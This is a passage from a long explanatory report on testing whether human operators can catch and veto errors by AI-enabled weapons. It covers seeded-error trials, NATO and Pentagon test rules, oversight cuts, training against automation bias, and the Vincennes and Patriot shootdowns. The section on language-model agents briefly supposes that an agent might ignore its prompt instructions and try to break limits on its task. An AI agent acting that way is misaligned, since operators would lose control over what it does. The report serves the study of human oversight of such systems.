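The testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for 59 errors, see a miss and then extend the test to 93, they give the crews a second chance to pass, and the confidence level falls below 95 percent.

The West Point cadets, who caught an estimated 69 of 100 wrong recommendations, would almost certainly fail all of these tests. For crews like them, estimating the miss rate makes more sense than trying to prove that it is tiny. If such a crew caught 41 of 59 seeded errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for its catch rate would run from about 57 to 80 percent. Someone would then have to decide whether that is good enough for the weapon.

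The same arithmetic applies to latency. If 59 independent refusals all take effect within the decision window, the testers can be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of refusals would do so. This holds whatever distribution the latencies follow. Only actual refusals produce a latency, so if crews refuse 70 percent of wrong recommendations, the testers would need about 85 seeded errors to collect 59 latencies.

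Testing at realistic error rates takes many hours. If the system makes ten proposals an hour and 1 percent are wrong, presenting 59 errors takes 590 hours of crew time, and presenting 299 takes 2,990. Planting errors in 10 percent of proposals cuts those hours by 90 percent, but it also keeps the crews suspicious. A reasonable compromise would be to run most shifts at the 10 percent rate and enough at 1 percent to measure how far the catch rate falls.

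### Why repeated trials on one crew count for less

The figure of 59 is valid only if each trial gives independent information, which is not the case when one crew does them all. Suppose nine crews in ten catch every error and the tenth misses half, so the average miss rate is 5 percent. If the testers give all 59 errors to one randomly chosen crew, they test only that crew, and there is a 90 percent chance that it is one that misses nothing. If they instead give one error to each of 59 crews, the chance of seeing no misses is about 5 percent.

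Statisticians often approximate this loss with a formula for the effective number of trials:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of errors, m is the number given to each crew, and ρ measures how alike the results within a crew are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different crews) to 1 (identical). If six crews each face ten errors and ρ is 0.2 (an invented value), the 60 trials give about as much information as 21 independent ones. The testers would need 17 crews with ten errors each to get the equivalent of 59 independent trials. They can estimate ρ beforehand from a pilot test with several crews.

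A crew also changes during a test, since it will look harder at buses after catching the first mislabelled one. Like the crews, the errors need to vary, because showing one mislabelled bus to 59 crews mainly reveals how people respond to that bus.

### Methods from NATO and TNO

A NATO research group worked for four years on how to build and check human control. The NATO Science and Technology Organization published the findings as *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec, an American trade publication. The group identified 17 methods, ranging from design guidelines to training for organisations and ways to measure situational awareness (how well a person understands what is happening). According to Nordic Defence Sector's summary, the group found no universal solution and recommended involving stakeholders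 from the early stages of development. This advice is sensible but leaves each weapon programme to choose its own combination of methods and its own pass mark.

The group also drafted requirements that a buyer could put into a contract. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by the British government scientists Boardman and McNeish, describes them. One requires a system to provide "sufficient time" for a trained person to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, decide and act. "Sufficient" is a deliberate placeholder that each project has to replace with a measurable criterion and an acceptance test, which will often involve users in a live or simulated setting. For the invented drone, the criterion might be that 95 percent of refusals take effect before the point of no return at ten proposals an hour. The test design above could then show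 whether the drone meets it.

The requirements cover six dimensions of control: freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. These resemble the five conditions for a real veto, but "freedom of choice" here means how many of the possible actions the user can choose. A drone whose screen offers "approve", "reject" and "wait" could score well on it even if the commander punishes everyone who presses "reject".

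TNO, a Dutch research institute, has studied what operators need to know under different arrangements. Its researcher Jurriaan van Diggelen chairs several NATO groups on the subject and wrote a paper with three colleagues that proposes methods for analysing, designing and evaluating human control. A later paper, *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025), describes several patterns of control, each of which depends on a different kind of knowledge.

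A person controlling a robot in real time needs an accurate picture of the robot's surroundings and activity. When a team controls it, as with a Reaper drone, no single member needs the whole picture as long as the team as a whole has it. A tester could therefore show only the intelligence analyst that a child is near the target, then check whether the warning reaches the pilot in time. Testing the pilot alone would miss a failure in communication between them.

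A weapon that nobody supervises after launch needs a different test. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles for up to two hours looking for a radar with a particular signature and attacks it without further instructions. Its user needs what they call anticipatory awareness, the ability to foresee what the weapon may encounter in that time. They also imagine a drone that photographs a village at low altitude, following a route that avoids sacred buildings, and comes across an unforeseen funeral procession. In their view, such a surprise could mean a loss of human control even though the drone followed its instructions exactly.

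Testers could measure how well the user anticipates what will happen on a mission. Before a simulated launch, the user writes down what the weapon might encounter and what it should do in each case. The testers then run the mission many times with realistic traffic, weather and civilians, and count the runs in which something important happens that isn't on the list. If this happens in 12 of 100 runs, the user needs a smaller area or a shorter search.

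### What the American test manuals require

According to slides from CSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, the Pentagon's instructions and manuals set out what testing is required, and its guidebooks explain how to do it. For developmental testing, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) came out in February, and its *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), on autonomous systems, followed in September with a section on Directive 3000.09.

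The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, governs operational testing. Its requirements are much closer to a test of the veto than the directive's general demand for realistic testing. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected limits. They must also evaluate users' ability "to recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors" in time to prevent unintended outcomes. Seeding errors in a test would be an obvious way to do this, though the manual doesn't prescribe it.

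Other provisions in the manual would support such a test. Testers must keep a separate set of test data that the developers never see, so a company can't train its software on the test cases. This data must include unfamiliar examples and allow for erroneous inputs. The manual also calls for simulating rare and dangerous conditions and trying to deceive the AI.

The manual's measures are less satisfactory. It defines "response time" as how quickly the system responds to its user. This includes the time between a stop command and the system stopping, but not the time the user takes to notice a problem and decide to act. It defines "workload" as how much work the system can handle. A programme could report both figures without measuring how busy its operators were, although another clause calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators during development. The manual sets no minimum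 number of trials or crews. It lets testers define what makes a test adequate, and its examples concern the variety and realism of the data, not the number of participants.

### Who checks the tests

The armed services run their own operational tests, and a Pentagon office called the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, reviews their plans and results. This review matters because a service that wants a weapon has a reason to accept a weak test of it. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered cuts to the office's staff. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) reports a reduction from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. The Office of Senator Warren (2026), citing congressional auditors, reports a reduction from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30. The starting figures differ partly because an authorised position may be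 vacant.

GAO auditors reviewed the reorganisation in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) and found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing of 173 weapon systems. That is almost six for each remaining civilian position, and some of those positions are administrative. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), some staff now have more programmes to follow, or programmes in fields they don't know, and GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". The office also lost outside help, at least for a time. In a letter quoted in CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*, the head of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which did technical work for the office, told staff that the Pentagon was ending all of those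 tasks.

Hegseth said that an internal review had found redundancy, and former officials told Defense One that the cuts might not affect safety, though they might make the office's second opinions worse. The services still have their own testers, so the veto can still be tested with fewer staff in the central office. But a veto test is easy to weaken in ways that only a specialist would notice, for example by using one experienced crew for all 59 errors. An official with six programmes to follow is less likely to notice this in a test plan. There may be even less oversight outside the largest programmes. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programmes and those on a faster acquisition route.

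### A Navy trial that went wrong before it began

An accident in California on 23 June 2025 shows why a test plan has to cover more than the mission. The US Navy was testing uncrewed boats, and a support boat was towing one out of Channel Islands Harbor. According to the Navy's account in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the uncrewed boat received an "inadvertent command" that turned on its engine, and it sped past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. The Navy halted the activity for a safety stand-down and said it was adding safety procedures.

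A Navy spokesperson didn't answer DefenseScoop's question about whether a person or a technical malfunction had sent the command. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* lists software failures among the reported causes. The Navy's account also doesn't mention whether anyone tried to stop the boat. The accident is therefore weak evidence about how well a human veto works, but it does show a situation that a test could miss. The boat was under tow and had no target, so a tester who sent stop commands only during simulated attacks would not have covered this case.

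A thorough test would include every state in which the machine can move or fire, including when it is being towed, refuelled or maintained. It would also check whether a stray command can start the machine, and whether someone nearby can cut the engine without going through the software. If the machine starts unexpectedly during a tow, there may be only a few seconds before a collision, which leaves little time to call a remote operator.

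The Navy had another accident a few weeks later. Officials were trying to fix a software glitch on an idling drone boat when another drone boat hit its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn. The boats came from rival manufacturers. A company could test its own boat thoroughly without discovering how it behaves near a competitor's stalled one, so testers also need to run the systems together.

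### Software updates and language-model agents

Critics can object that even a perfect test applies only to the software version the crews used. An update may fix the errors they had learned to spot and introduce others. Suppose the old software often mistook buses for trucks at night, so crews checked every truck after dark. The new software identifies buses well but mislabels ambulances in rain. It may be more accurate overall, yet the crews could catch a smaller share of its mistakes because they are still checking for the old error.

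The objection holds for the crew's ability to recognise errors, but it is much weaker for the stop mechanism. If a separate gate enforces the stop, as in the simulated drone that Borghoff and colleagues tested, and the update changes only the software that picks targets, the earlier results for the gate should still hold. Testers have to confirm that nothing else has changed, such as the load on a shared computer or the position of the reject button. Keeping the gate separate therefore reduces the testing needed after an update.

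Boardman and McNeish list rapid testing when a system is refined, retrained or adapted, though they say reassessing control during an operation will be hard. The American manual requires programme managers to define in advance what will trigger new operational testing after fielding. It also instructs testers to automate as much of the work as they can. A program can test the machine by resending thousands of stop commands overnight, but it can't show whether a tired operator will notice a mislabelled ambulance.

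The amount of testing depends on how often the software changes. With a new version every 30 days, the interval in the Pentagon's strategy for commercial AI models, repeating the 590-hour test each time would keep about four crews busy on 40-hour weeks. The 299-error test would need about 18 crews. Testers could save time by running the old and new software on the same 10,000 recorded scenes. If the two disagree on 100 scenes, the crews can begin with those. The manual calls this differential testing. It won't find errors that both versions make, or errors that occur only in situations missing from the recordings, so crews would still need to run the full test occasionally.

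Language-model agents are harder to test. These are programs in which a model like those behind chatbots plans and carries out a series of steps. An agent might search intelligence reports, write a case for a strike and send it to an officer. The same request can produce a different search and a different argument each time, so a difference between two versions may be due to chance. Testers would have to repeat each case many times to tell whether the difference is real. There are also far too many possible requests to sample the way one can sample pictures of vehicles. And testers can't seed only wrong labels, because an agent's mistake may be that it never opened a relevant report.

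TNO's patterns of control help explain the difficulty. A person who gives a system only a goal needs to understand how it turns goals into actions. Van Diggelen and colleagues use the example of car navigation, where drivers know that the route will follow roads and traffic rules. It is much less clear what an officer should expect from an agent told to "find the battery that fired on us". Boardman and McNeish cite a review by Tsamados and Taddeo, who think that supervision by a person ready to intervene is a poor model for such systems.

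The U.S. Department of Defense's test manual excludes generative AI, the category that includes language models, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The Pentagon intends to extend the manual to both once test procedures for them mature. Oddly, its instructions to testers still include planning for "hallucinations", the invented statements that language models are known to produce. The general rules on operational testing still apply, but testers have no specific procedures for the type of AI that the Pentagon wants to adopt fastest.

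If testers can't cover everything an agent might do, the army can restrict what the agent is allowed to do. For example, an agent could be allowed to summarise reports but not to propose targets, or to propose targets only from a list that people have already checked. Software outside the agent would have to enforce the limit, because the agent might not follow an instruction in its prompt. Testers could then concentrate on the permitted task and on attempts to break the limit. The manual also provides for reverting to an earlier version or a safer mode when a system performs badly, but this helps only if the earlier version passed its own test.

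Narrowing the agent's task reduces the problem more than it may seem to, but doesn't remove it. An agent that only writes summaries can still leave out that a family has moved into the building. The officer then approves the strike despite having a working reject button and plenty of time, because nothing in the summary gives a reason to reject it. To find out whether officers catch this kind of mistake, testers would have to deliberately leave facts out of summaries and count how often officers open the original report.

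## Whether training produces operators who intervene well

An army can try to show that its officers would notice a missing fact in a summary by citing the courses they have taken, their understanding of how AI works, or their success at catching errors when they are busy and not expecting any. Only the last is evidence of a working safeguard, because it shows how officers perform under realistic conditions.

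In a trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Half of the doctors received suggestions without errors, and the other half received suggestions with errors planted by the researchers in three of the six cases. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9 percent in the first group and 73.3 percent in the second, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the flawed suggestions did no harm in the three unaltered cases, they lowered accuracy by about 28 points in each of the altered ones. About 70 percent of the doctors chose to use the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

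The trial had no untrained group, so doctors without the course might have done even worse. But a hospital couldn't treat the course certificate as proof that a doctor catches the machine's mistakes.

### What West Point teaches about AI

West Point's *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a compulsory first-year course, AI105, that introduces computing, cyberspace and AI, and another core course in which cadets use generative AI in projects. Cadets who aren't majoring in engineering can take three courses in programming, data engineering and building AI models, and the academy also offers an AI minor. The material covers legal, ethical and security questions as well as technical skills. The description includes no exercise in which cadets must catch a wrong recommendation, and much of it concerns getting more work out of AI.

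AI105 became compulsory with the Class of 2029, which entered the academy in the summer of 2025. The new requirement can't explain why the cadets tested in May 2025 followed wrong AI advice less often than the public did. Those cadets had encountered AI in other ways, including through the academy's theme for 2024–25, "The Human and the Machine".

Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), is stronger than the study's conclusion. Kahn and colleagues write that the cadets' training appears to make appropriate use of AI more likely, but that they can't prove it. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

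### Other explanations for the cadets' results

One problem is that the cadets who responded may not represent the whole course. The course director emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey. The other 293 may have been less interested in the subject or less careful. If they would have followed wrong advice as often as the public did, the rate for the whole course would be about 14 percent instead of 8.3, and more than half of the cadets' advantage over the public would disappear. That assumption is pessimistic, but the data don't rule it out.

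Kahn and colleagues compare the cadets with people surveyed three years earlier. They argue that the comparison is fair because identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and they doubt that the average person learned much about AI in those years. However, they attribute part of the cadets' higher scores on AI background to the spread of AI tools since 2022. Testing a new sample of the public would have avoided the three-year gap.

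The statistical adjustment for the cadets' higher practice scores is also weaker than it looks. Each person's score came from only five rounds, so luck alone could easily move it by 20 percentage points, and adjusting for such a rough measure removes only part of any real difference in skill. Skill does seem to matter in a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, where wrong AI feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points, compared with 4.8 points for all participants.

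The strongest reason to doubt that lessons about AI made the difference is that the cadets also rarely changed their answers after human advice. They did so in 6.5 percent of cases after advice from an algorithm and 6.1 percent after advice from a human analyst, compared with 12.1 and 11.1 percent for the public. A course on AI is unlikely to make cadets ignore human analysts as well. They probably had better reason to trust their initial answers, or were more reluctant to change their minds. Their education may have contributed to either, but the study can't separate its effect from the kind of person West Point admits.

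### An experiment that could show cause

Random assignment would solve most of these problems. West Point could draw lots to decide which first-year cadets take AI105 in the autumn and which take it in the spring. In December, cadets from both groups would do the same compulsory identification task, which would include unannounced wrong recommendations. If the autumn group caught more errors without rejecting more correct recommendations, and the gap was too large to be chance, the course would be the likely cause.

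A second test in May would show whether the benefit lasts. By then everyone would have taken the course, but the autumn group would have finished it five months earlier. Different cadets should take each test, because meeting a wrong recommendation in December could make people more careful. The May test could also include a new task, such as checking an AI-written intelligence summary, to see whether the skill carries over.

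If each cadet faced one wrong recommendation, about 220 cadets in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 18 to 9 percent in the share who follow it.

### Letting trainees see the machine fail

Psychologists in Berlin tested a more direct method than a course. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. They later excluded one student for not following instructions. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could call up the underlying readings to check the aid.

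During training, all the students heard that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. Half of them also saw it fail, when it stayed silent during two of ten faults. In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80 percent failed to notice in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen the aid fail in training.

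When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the figures were 22 and 18 percent. The first group had learned about as much from one surprise as the second had from the training. Learning the lesson beforehand matters much more in an operations room than in a simulator, because a crew's first surprise there may be a strike on a family.

The training had a narrow effect, though. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74 percent of the students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. The effect was similarly narrow in an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise. Trainees who had met wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but watched the system no more closely while the aid was silent. A drone crew that has practised rejecting mislabelled buses may therefore be no better at spotting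 a bus that the software never flagged.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used a similar simulation with 88 students, randomly assigned to four groups of 22. Two groups received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Then, after either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, every group received a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students without the early failure followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had experienced it.

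Most of that difference came from the shorter sessions.

| Correct diagnoses before the final error | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (30 minutes) | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 (two hours) | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

The numbers are too small to show that the benefit wore off. Students who had seen the early failure also kept checking slightly more throughout the longer session, opening 97.4 percent of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0 percent for students who had not. Still, the table is weak evidence that one bad experience in training will protect a crew for a year, and neither experiment retested anyone weeks or months later.

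Thorough checking didn't always help either. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, but most of those five apparently looked at the readings without taking them in. In a drill that only logged which windows a crew opened, operators like these would pass as careful.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions can't prevent it. The Berlin results fit this if "prevent" means "eliminate". But a fall from nine errors in 44 to two would be worthwhile if soldiers responded as the engineering students did.

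Medical educators are interested in the same approach. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends running simulations in which the AI is set up to be wrong, and having clinicians make their own assessment before they see its advice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's limits and then practiced using a chatbot. Such exercises could be adapted for targeting officers at little cost, although nobody has shown that the benefit would be the same.

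### Whether relying on AI wears down judgement

Daily work may undo what training achieves. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that people usually take over from an automated system when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than average. A targeting officer who has accepted the software's labels for a year may have had little practice at interpreting video without it.

Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, extend the concern to moral judgement in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They draw on Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just acts, and argue that commanders who repeatedly defer to software lose the habit of deliberating, even if the software improves their decisions. They call this "moral deskilling". Their argument is philosophical, and they offer no measurements. They also accept that routinely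 ignoring a useful tool would be imprudent.

Some experimental evidence makes the concern plausible. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestions were right, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the images correctly and very experienced ones 82.3 percent. When the suggestions were wrong, the figures fell to 19.8 and 45.5 percent. The two groups differed little when the suggestions were right, so if reliance on AI did wear down an officer's skill, a headquarters might see no change in ordinary work.

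People can also keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it, as Vicente and Matute found. In the later experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples with help from a biased AI and then without it, and a warning that the AI could be wrong reduced this effect. An officer who has worked with targeting software for months may therefore be a less independent check on it than a newcomer, though the newcomer may have less skill.

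None of this evidence comes from following the same people through months of use to see whether they get worse. The mammogram study compared readers with different amounts of experience, and the inexperienced ones may never have had the skill. Even the very experienced readers were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion, so preserving skill would not be enough by itself.

Armies could measure skill loss directly and cheaply by testing crews without the software's recommendations. A crew would classify a set of recorded scenes before it started using the software, then classify new scenes of equal difficulty every few months. A similar crew that doesn't use the software would take the same tests. If only the first crew's scores fell, the software would be the likely reason, and that crew would need more practice without it.

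### A drill that could certify a crew

A certification drill tests whether a particular crew can supervise a system now, whereas testers before fielding try to find out whether crews in general can. The drill could run during ordinary training shifts, with unannounced errors among the system's proposals. If a crew reviews 100 proposals a shift, including two wrong ones in each of ten shifts would give 20 errors without making mistakes seem common. A refusal that arrives after the point of no return would count as a miss, so the score would reflect the latency limit.

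If the pass mark is 17 of 20, a crew that catches 90 percent of errors on average would pass 87 percent of the time, and one that catches 70 percent would pass 11 percent of the time. With two retakes, the weaker crew's chance of passing would rise to 29 percent, so a crew that fails should retrain before it tries again. The Berlin experiments suggest a separate score for targets that the software should have flagged but didn't, because a crew can be good at catching one kind of error and poor at catching the other.

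Like the tests before fielding, the drill needs a limit on how often operators reject correct recommendations, say 10 percent. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) rejected about 39 percent of an AI's wrong advice but also about 28 percent of its correct advice, so they could barely tell the two apart. When they used a second version of the display instead of the first, they accepted more of the correct advice (77.4 percent, up from 67.8) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4 percent, down from 43.8). Scoring only the errors caught would favor the first display, although participants were no better at judging the advice with it.

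Sometimes the right response is not to intervene. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches, because manually correcting the flight computer makes a crash more likely.

Under a limit on needless refusals, a crew that fears failing may learn to approve doubtful targets. The army could reduce that risk by applying the limit only in the drill, where a panel has already agreed on the right answers, and by responding to a failure with retraining instead of a bad appraisal. An official outside the crew's chain of command could check whether people who refuse live recommendations receive worse appraisals or postings. Promotions take years, so the official should also ask crews in confidence what happened the last time someone refused.

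The certificate should expire, but no experiment yet shows when. An army could start by making it valid for six months and retest different crews after one, three, six and twelve months. If the share of errors caught falls below the pass mark by the sixth month, the certificate should last three months instead. It should also end early if a software update changes the kinds of mistakes the system makes or a key crew member is replaced.

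No public record shows an armed force certifying crews for AI-assisted targeting in this way. The certificate that Directive 3000.09 requires comes closest, but it has no pass mark for errors caught. Kahn argues that armed forces are unusually well placed to manage automation bias because they control their people's training and procedures. A West Point task force is defining the knowledge, skills and attitudes cadets should have at graduation, and it could include a minimum score for catching seeded errors.

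## What accident investigations show

Inquiries into military accidents can show how trained crews behaved with real weapons. If the weapon recorded data, investigators can also compare what was on the crew's screens with what the crew believed. Two well-documented cases involved opposite errors. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser shot down an airliner even though the ship's combat system had tracked it correctly. In 2003 an American missile battery's software mistook a British aircraft for a missile, and the crew shot it down.

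### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the Vincennes hit the airliner with two missiles, killing about 290 people.

The cruiser carried Aegis, a combat system with a long-range radar, computers and displays. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, matched the system's data tapes with the crew's testimony. Distances are in nautical miles and times in Universal Time.

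| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New track at 47 miles, transponder code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, climbing, same code | The identification supervisor reports a military code; the track gets the label "F-14" |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, climbing | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
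| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet, climbing | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, climbing | Soon afterwards, a crew member reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, climbing | The ship launches two missiles |

A transponder is a radio that answers challenges with a code. Only military aircraft use Mode II, while both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III. Flight 655 sent code 6760 in Mode III, which was consistent with an airliner but didn't prove it was one.

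The mistaken identification began at about 06:50, when the identification supervisor saw, on a separate display, a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the area from which the display accepted replies stayed over the airport until someone moved it by hand. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far. Aegis's main computers never linked the code to the airliner.

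The inquiry doesn't support the claim by Kahn and colleagues that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. Aegis correctly displayed the aircraft's height, speed and transponder code, and the crew had to work out the rest. When Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed Fogarty's report, he pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type.

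When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, began reporting that it was descending. He repeated this in every gap on the internal voice circuit and was shouting by the end. His own readout would have shown the aircraft climbing. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of a story unconsciously distorts new data to fit it. Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator had confused altitude with range, which was falling as the aircraft approached.

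The senior air-defence officer passed these reports to Captain Will Rogers as fact. The readout in front of that officer showed the opposite, but he told investigators that he'd had "no reason to doubt" his colleagues. Rogers relied on large screens that couldn't show altitude, and his was set to the gunboats. He left the numerical readouts to operators he considered better trained to use them. The case is therefore a poor example of algorithm aversion, because the officers who made the decision apparently erred more by not looking at the correct figure than by distrusting it.

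Some people doubted that the aircraft was a threat. At 06:51 one officer saw it slowly climbing, jumped up and told Rogers that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two crew members recalled recognising a pilgrim flight and telling a senior officer, who didn't remember hearing it. The frigate's captain judged the aircraft to be no threat, partly because it was emitting no fighter radar signals. The published timeline, from which censors removed many entries, contains no message passing either judgement to the Vincennes, so the person with the firing key apparently never heard that a second reviewer had reached a better answer.

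The airliner's failure to answer warnings also made it seem hostile. In the month before the accident, American ships in the region had issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. A crew with that experience would expect a challenged aircraft to be military. But the Vincennes had addressed its warnings to an "unknown aircraft" on a certain course and speed, or to an Iranian fighter, so an airline pilot might not have realised they were meant for him. Fogarty thought the pilot probably wasn't listening to the distress frequency anyway, because he was busy with the climb and with air traffic control.

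### Whether a correct reading would have stopped the launch

Fogarty estimated that Rogers decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of a possible threat. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, counted only the aircraft's final approach and put the decision window at less than a minute. Rogers had gained some time by holding fire at 20 miles, where his air-defence officer asked to engage. At the airliner's speed, the next 10 miles took just over a minute and a half.

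The first report that the aircraft was descending came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. That was too little time to determine who was flying it, but enough to read its altitude from a console.

Fogarty and the two officers who reviewed his report disagreed about how much this mattered. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data. Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. He also argued that without the F-14 label, the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and the crew would probably have acted the same way.

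Crowe's first argument seems to conflict with another of Fogarty's findings, that altitude was among the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent. Rogers had also held fire at 20 miles partly because the ship detected no fighter radar, which shows that evidence could make him wait. But if Crowe's second argument is right, the safeguard was even weaker than the mistaken altitude suggests, because Rogers had to treat the aircraft as hostile until something proved otherwise, and the ship's sensors couldn't prove that an approaching aircraft was harmless.

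The ship's records showed no sign of these problems. Before it left for the Gulf, the Vincennes held the Navy's top ratings for personnel and training, although it left early and so missed two exercises that ships normally completed first. The officer coordinating the ship's air defence hadn't finished qualifying for the post. The petty officer who reported the descent thought him weak and had begun to take the lead himself.

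Fogarty recommended letting the large screens show altitude and studying whether the transponder display could follow the selected aircraft automatically. He also suggested live missile exercises in which some of the approaching drones would fly like airliners, near simulated enemies, and send the right codes. Such an exercise would be a seeded test of whether a crew holds fire.

### The Patriot shootdowns

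On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. An American battery armed with Patriot missiles, which can shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles, was watching for Iraqi missiles. Its radar display misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic identification request, got no answer and fired, killing the Tornado's two crew members.

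The Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), lists several causes that together produced the mistake. The software recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight path, using broad criteria meant to cover the many types found worldwide, and the Tornado's descent matched those criteria. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

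The aircraft's transponder would have prevented the mistake if it had worked. The most likely fault was a power failure, which the cockpit might not have displayed, in which case the crew would have had no reason to follow the procedure for returning without a transponder. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery hadn't loaded the codes needed to check it. The battery may have lacked them because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

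The crew had about one minute to decide. According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot crews trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew was fully trained, but its training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms or the threats specific to Iraq. If the crew had waited a little longer, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the training discouraged waiting, which would also have felt dangerous because a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for the crew's own radar.

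The British summary describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning without its normal links to other units. The crew launched the missile. An evaluator who searched accident reports for the word "autonomous" could easily misclassify this as a case in which the weapon fired by itself.

A second Patriot shootdown, in April, killed an American fighter pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies as Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the battery's radar.

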